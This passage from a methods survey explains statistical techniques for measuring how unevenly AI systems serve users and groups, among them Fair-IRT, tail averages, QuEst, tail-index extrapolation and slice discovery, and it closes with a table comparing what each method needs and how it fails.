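If a model gives a man a 70% chance of a high income and an otherwise identical woman 45%, its fairness score is 0.75, which is 1 minus the gap between the two predictions. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues use a version of item response theory based on the beta distribution. A model's latent score is its ability to make fair predictions. A person's difficulty is close to 1 if nearly all the models treat that person unfairly. A person has negative discrimination if the less fair models treat that person more fairly than the fairer models do.

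Xu and colleagues fitted Fair-IRT to 24 models that predicted whether people in US census data earned over $50,000, using 1,000 people as items. The most accurate model was not the fairest. In a simpler version that gave every item the same discrimination, one person with a difficulty of 0.78 had an expected fairness score of 0.84 with the fairest model but 0.23 with one of the linear models.

When a person's score is low for every model, Xu and colleagues attribute the unfairness to the individual's characteristics. The cause could also be a fault in the training data, since all 24 models learned from the same dataset. Fair-IRT needs many models that differ in fairness, and it handles one characteristic and one measure of fairness at a time. It also measures unequal treatment, not poor service, so a person who gets equally bad predictions whether recorded as male or female receives a perfect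 score.

### Worst groups and tail averages

A worst-group score describes only the group with the lowest average or the largest gap. It is easy to explain, but Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that reliably testing the largest gap requires a number of results that grows in proportion to the number of groups. If the evaluator instead tests the average gap over the worst share of groups, the number required grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 would then take at most ten times as many results instead of 100 times. However, a single failing group has less influence on the average. If the worst tenth contains ten groups, one with a gap of 30 points and nine with none, the average gap is only 3 points.

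Conditional value at risk is the average score over a chosen share of the worst cases, which can be users, groups, prompts or runs. In the opening example of 95 users at 92 and five at 52, the average over the lowest tenth is 72, so it reflects the five users whom the 0.10 quantile misses. If those five fell to 40, the average would drop to 66. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, this average has a standard error of about 0.19 with 100 users, compared with 0.17 for the 0.10 quantile. It is also more sensitive than the quantile to faulty records, since one very low score can change it substantially.

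Tail averages may rank models much as ordinary averages do. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models judge the harm in 11 models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts. They argue that averages understate extreme behaviour and recommend the average over the worst 5% of prompts. But the two measures ranked the models identically except for one neighbouring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tail average still shows how severe the worst responses are, but it is taken over prompts rather than users.

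A complete run of an AI agent can require many model calls, so measuring the worst runs takes a lot of compute. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* proposes starting with a small pilot, then allocating more calls to the steps whose uncertain outcomes most affect the average over the worst runs.

### Combining trusted and cheap ratings

An evaluator may be able to afford human ratings of only 100 conversations but have a language model rate thousands. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, combine the two to estimate quantiles, tail averages and similar measures:

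estimate = T + λ × (C − c)

T is the measure calculated from the trusted ratings, c is the same measure from the cheap ratings of the same conversations, and C is the same measure from the cheap ratings of the large set. The weight λ controls how much the cheap ratings count.

Suppose the evaluator wants the average over the worst 20% of conversations. The trusted ratings of 100 conversations give 45, the cheap ratings of those conversations give 60, and the cheap ratings of 2,000 others give 56. The cheap ratings are too high, but the 4-point difference between the two sets suggests that the 100 conversations went slightly better than usual. With λ = 1, the full difference is subtracted from 45 and the estimate is 41. With λ = 0.5, half is subtracted and the estimate is 43.

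QuEst sets λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. The gain depends on how strongly the tail estimates from the trusted and cheap ratings correlate. With these sample sizes, the result would be about as precise as one from 260 trusted ratings if the correlation were 0.8, but only about 130 if it were 0.5.

In one experiment, Deng and colleagues used QuEst to estimate the quality of the worst fifth of news summaries on three criteria. They used 100 ratings from Llama 3.1 70B, which they treated as trusted, and 10,000 from the smaller 8B version. QuEst reduced the volume of the combined confidence region by 34% when they calculated a separate interval for each criterion, but by only 7% when they modelled the criteria jointly. Because the trusted ratings came from a model, the experiment shows that QuEst can reproduce a larger model's judgements, but not that it can reproduce people's.

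QuEst assumes that both sets of conversations come from the same population. An evaluator comparing groups needs trusted ratings from each one, because the cheap judge's errors may differ between groups.

### Estimates beyond the observed data

Direct measurement provides little information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. One way to estimate how common they are is to fit a curve to the worst observed cases and extend it. The curve's shape depends on a number called the tail index. For harm scores, an index of 0 means extreme cases become exponentially rarer as the score rises, a positive index means they become rarer more slowly, and a negative index means the score has a maximum.

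In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the tail index distinguishes models with the same average toxicity and the same average over the worst tenth. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the completions for toxicity. Zhou fixed five checks in advance: the two models being compared had to have practically equal averages and practically equal tail averages, there had to be enough extreme cases, the curve had to fit, and the index had to stay stable when the cutoff for "extreme" changed.

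The last three checks each caught a false positive:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
- All four models seemed to have heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. This was an artefact of toxicity scores piling up near their maximum of 1. On the logit scale, the indices were between −0.18 and 0.
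- At one of five cutoffs, two models differed by 0.139, but the difference was not stable at nearby cutoffs.

No pair of models passed every check. Zhou then rescored the responses by how improbable their wording was to a language model, and the curve did not fit any of the models, so the claim about tail shape failed under both scorers. This is weak evidence that tail shapes never differ, because only one pair was similar enough to compare under the first scorer. Its difference of 0.095 was just below the required minimum of 0.10, and the checks would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

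The result is a stronger warning against extrapolation. If an evaluator fits a curve to the worst 5% of 1,000 users, there are only 50 cases, and the tail index has a standard error of about 0.14. The worst-served user in 10,000 is predicted to lie beyond the cutoff by 4.6 times the curve's scale if the index is −0.1 and by 8.6 times if it is 0.1, and the data could not distinguish these predictions. Quantiles and tail averages that lie within the data do not depend on the fitted curve, and Zhou considers tail averages the appropriate choice for these toxicity scores.

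*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids extrapolation by sampling in stages. Each stage keeps the tenth of the prompts with the worst responses, starting from a random set, and generates variations whose responses are at least as bad. If three stages each keep a tenth and 30% of the final prompts exceed the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models gave extremely long responses. The probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, and the paper warns against reading them as rates in actual use. The method could work with simulated users, but an evaluator cannot generate variations on a real person.

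### Groups that nobody labelled

All the group comparisons so far require labels. Without labels, an evaluator can look for a hidden cluster by fitting a mixture model, which assumes that users come from two or more populations with different success rates. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* applies mixtures of beta distributions to a single AI system, with the test questions or prompt templates as the cases. An evaluator could do the same with users as the cases.

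Suppose 90% of users succeed 90% of the time and the rest, a badly served cluster, succeed 50% of the time. A user with five successes on ten equally difficult items has a 95% probability of being in that cluster, while a user with seven has an 18% probability. The model can therefore show that a badly served cluster probably exists and who is likely to be in it, but not what its members have in common.

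Slice discovery searches for a description of the cases where a model does badly. According to *BehaviorBox*, early methods searched recorded characteristics, while later ones grouped cases by learned numerical representations of their content. *AIA²*, for example, groups cases that resemble each other in both meaning and the model's predictions. *CB-SLICE* recovered known error groups in image classifiers more accurately than earlier methods, but it works only with classifiers that predict through human-readable concepts. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which errors a person should label in a toxicity classification task. On several slices, this achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

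*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a psychometric method for finding groups in which test items behave differently. To test age, for example, the algorithm sorts cases by age and adds up how far each error departs from the average. If the running total moves further from zero than chance would explain, the algorithm splits the cases at that age and searches each part again. A second test checks for differences in the spread of errors, so it could flag a group with a normal average but unusually variable service, as quantile regression is also meant to do. Applied to users' scores, it would also flag a group whose scores varied more only because their tests were shorter.

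In simulations with 500 cases and a moderate difference in average error, the better version of FairTree detected a minority of 100 in 91% of datasets but a minority of 50 in only 32%. Debelak also tested SliceLine, a popular slice-search program. With its default setting, it found none of the differences in average error. With a more sensitive setting, it reported a pattern in 94% of the 100-case datasets that contained no real pattern.

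A search can therefore find a convincing slice by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) ran SliceLine on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions about long documents. The model got 51% wrong overall, and SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%. They then tested 41 properties of the questions by comparing the differences in error rates with those from randomly shuffled labels, and none passed. In a related analysis, the one property that beat the shuffled labels had a gap of 36 points, which shrank to 5 on questions held back for checking.

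Their test can find strong patterns, as it did in a task built so that some questions needed more lookups, where the error rates were 65% and 7.5%. But with samples of 115 to 160 questions, it reliably detected only gaps of about 36 to 47 points, so the negative result does not rule out moderate gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found the same patterns and gave fewer false alarms in simulations with no real patterns, so an evaluator has little reason to prefer the new test. With either method, the evaluator should confirm a discovered slice on cases not used to find it.

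### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | Group labels and comparable items | Groups served worse on average | Can miss a few badly served members |
| Empirical Bayes | Many related groups | More precise averages for small groups | Pulls unusual groups towards the others |
| Mixed model | Repeated results for each user and question | Whether users differ more than chance would produce | Usually assumes equal spread in every group |
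| Fair-IRT | Many models and a characteristic to switch | People whom most models treat unequally | Misses equally bad treatment |
| Worst-group score | Many results in every group | The group with the largest gap | Chance lowers the lowest of many scores |
| Tail average | Enough cases in the tail | How bad service is for the worst share | One faulty record can distort it |
| QuEst | Some trusted ratings and many cheap ones | More precise tail measures | Gains little when the ratings disagree |
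| Mixture model | Several results for each user | Hidden clusters of users | Does not explain what members share |
| Slice discovery | Recorded characteristics or content | Possible descriptions of weak groups | Finds accidental patterns |
| Item response theory with quantile regression | Group labels, many users, and enough overlapping items for each | Low quantiles adjusted for difficulty | Measurement error can create or hide a tail |

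The methods need very different numbers of answers. Detecting a fall in average success from 90% to 80% takes about 200 answers in each group if every answer comes from a different user. The combined method might need 100 users with 25 items each, or 2,500 answers per group, and still estimate the 0.10 quantile only roughly. An evaluator who can collect only limited data should therefore start with averages and low-score counts.
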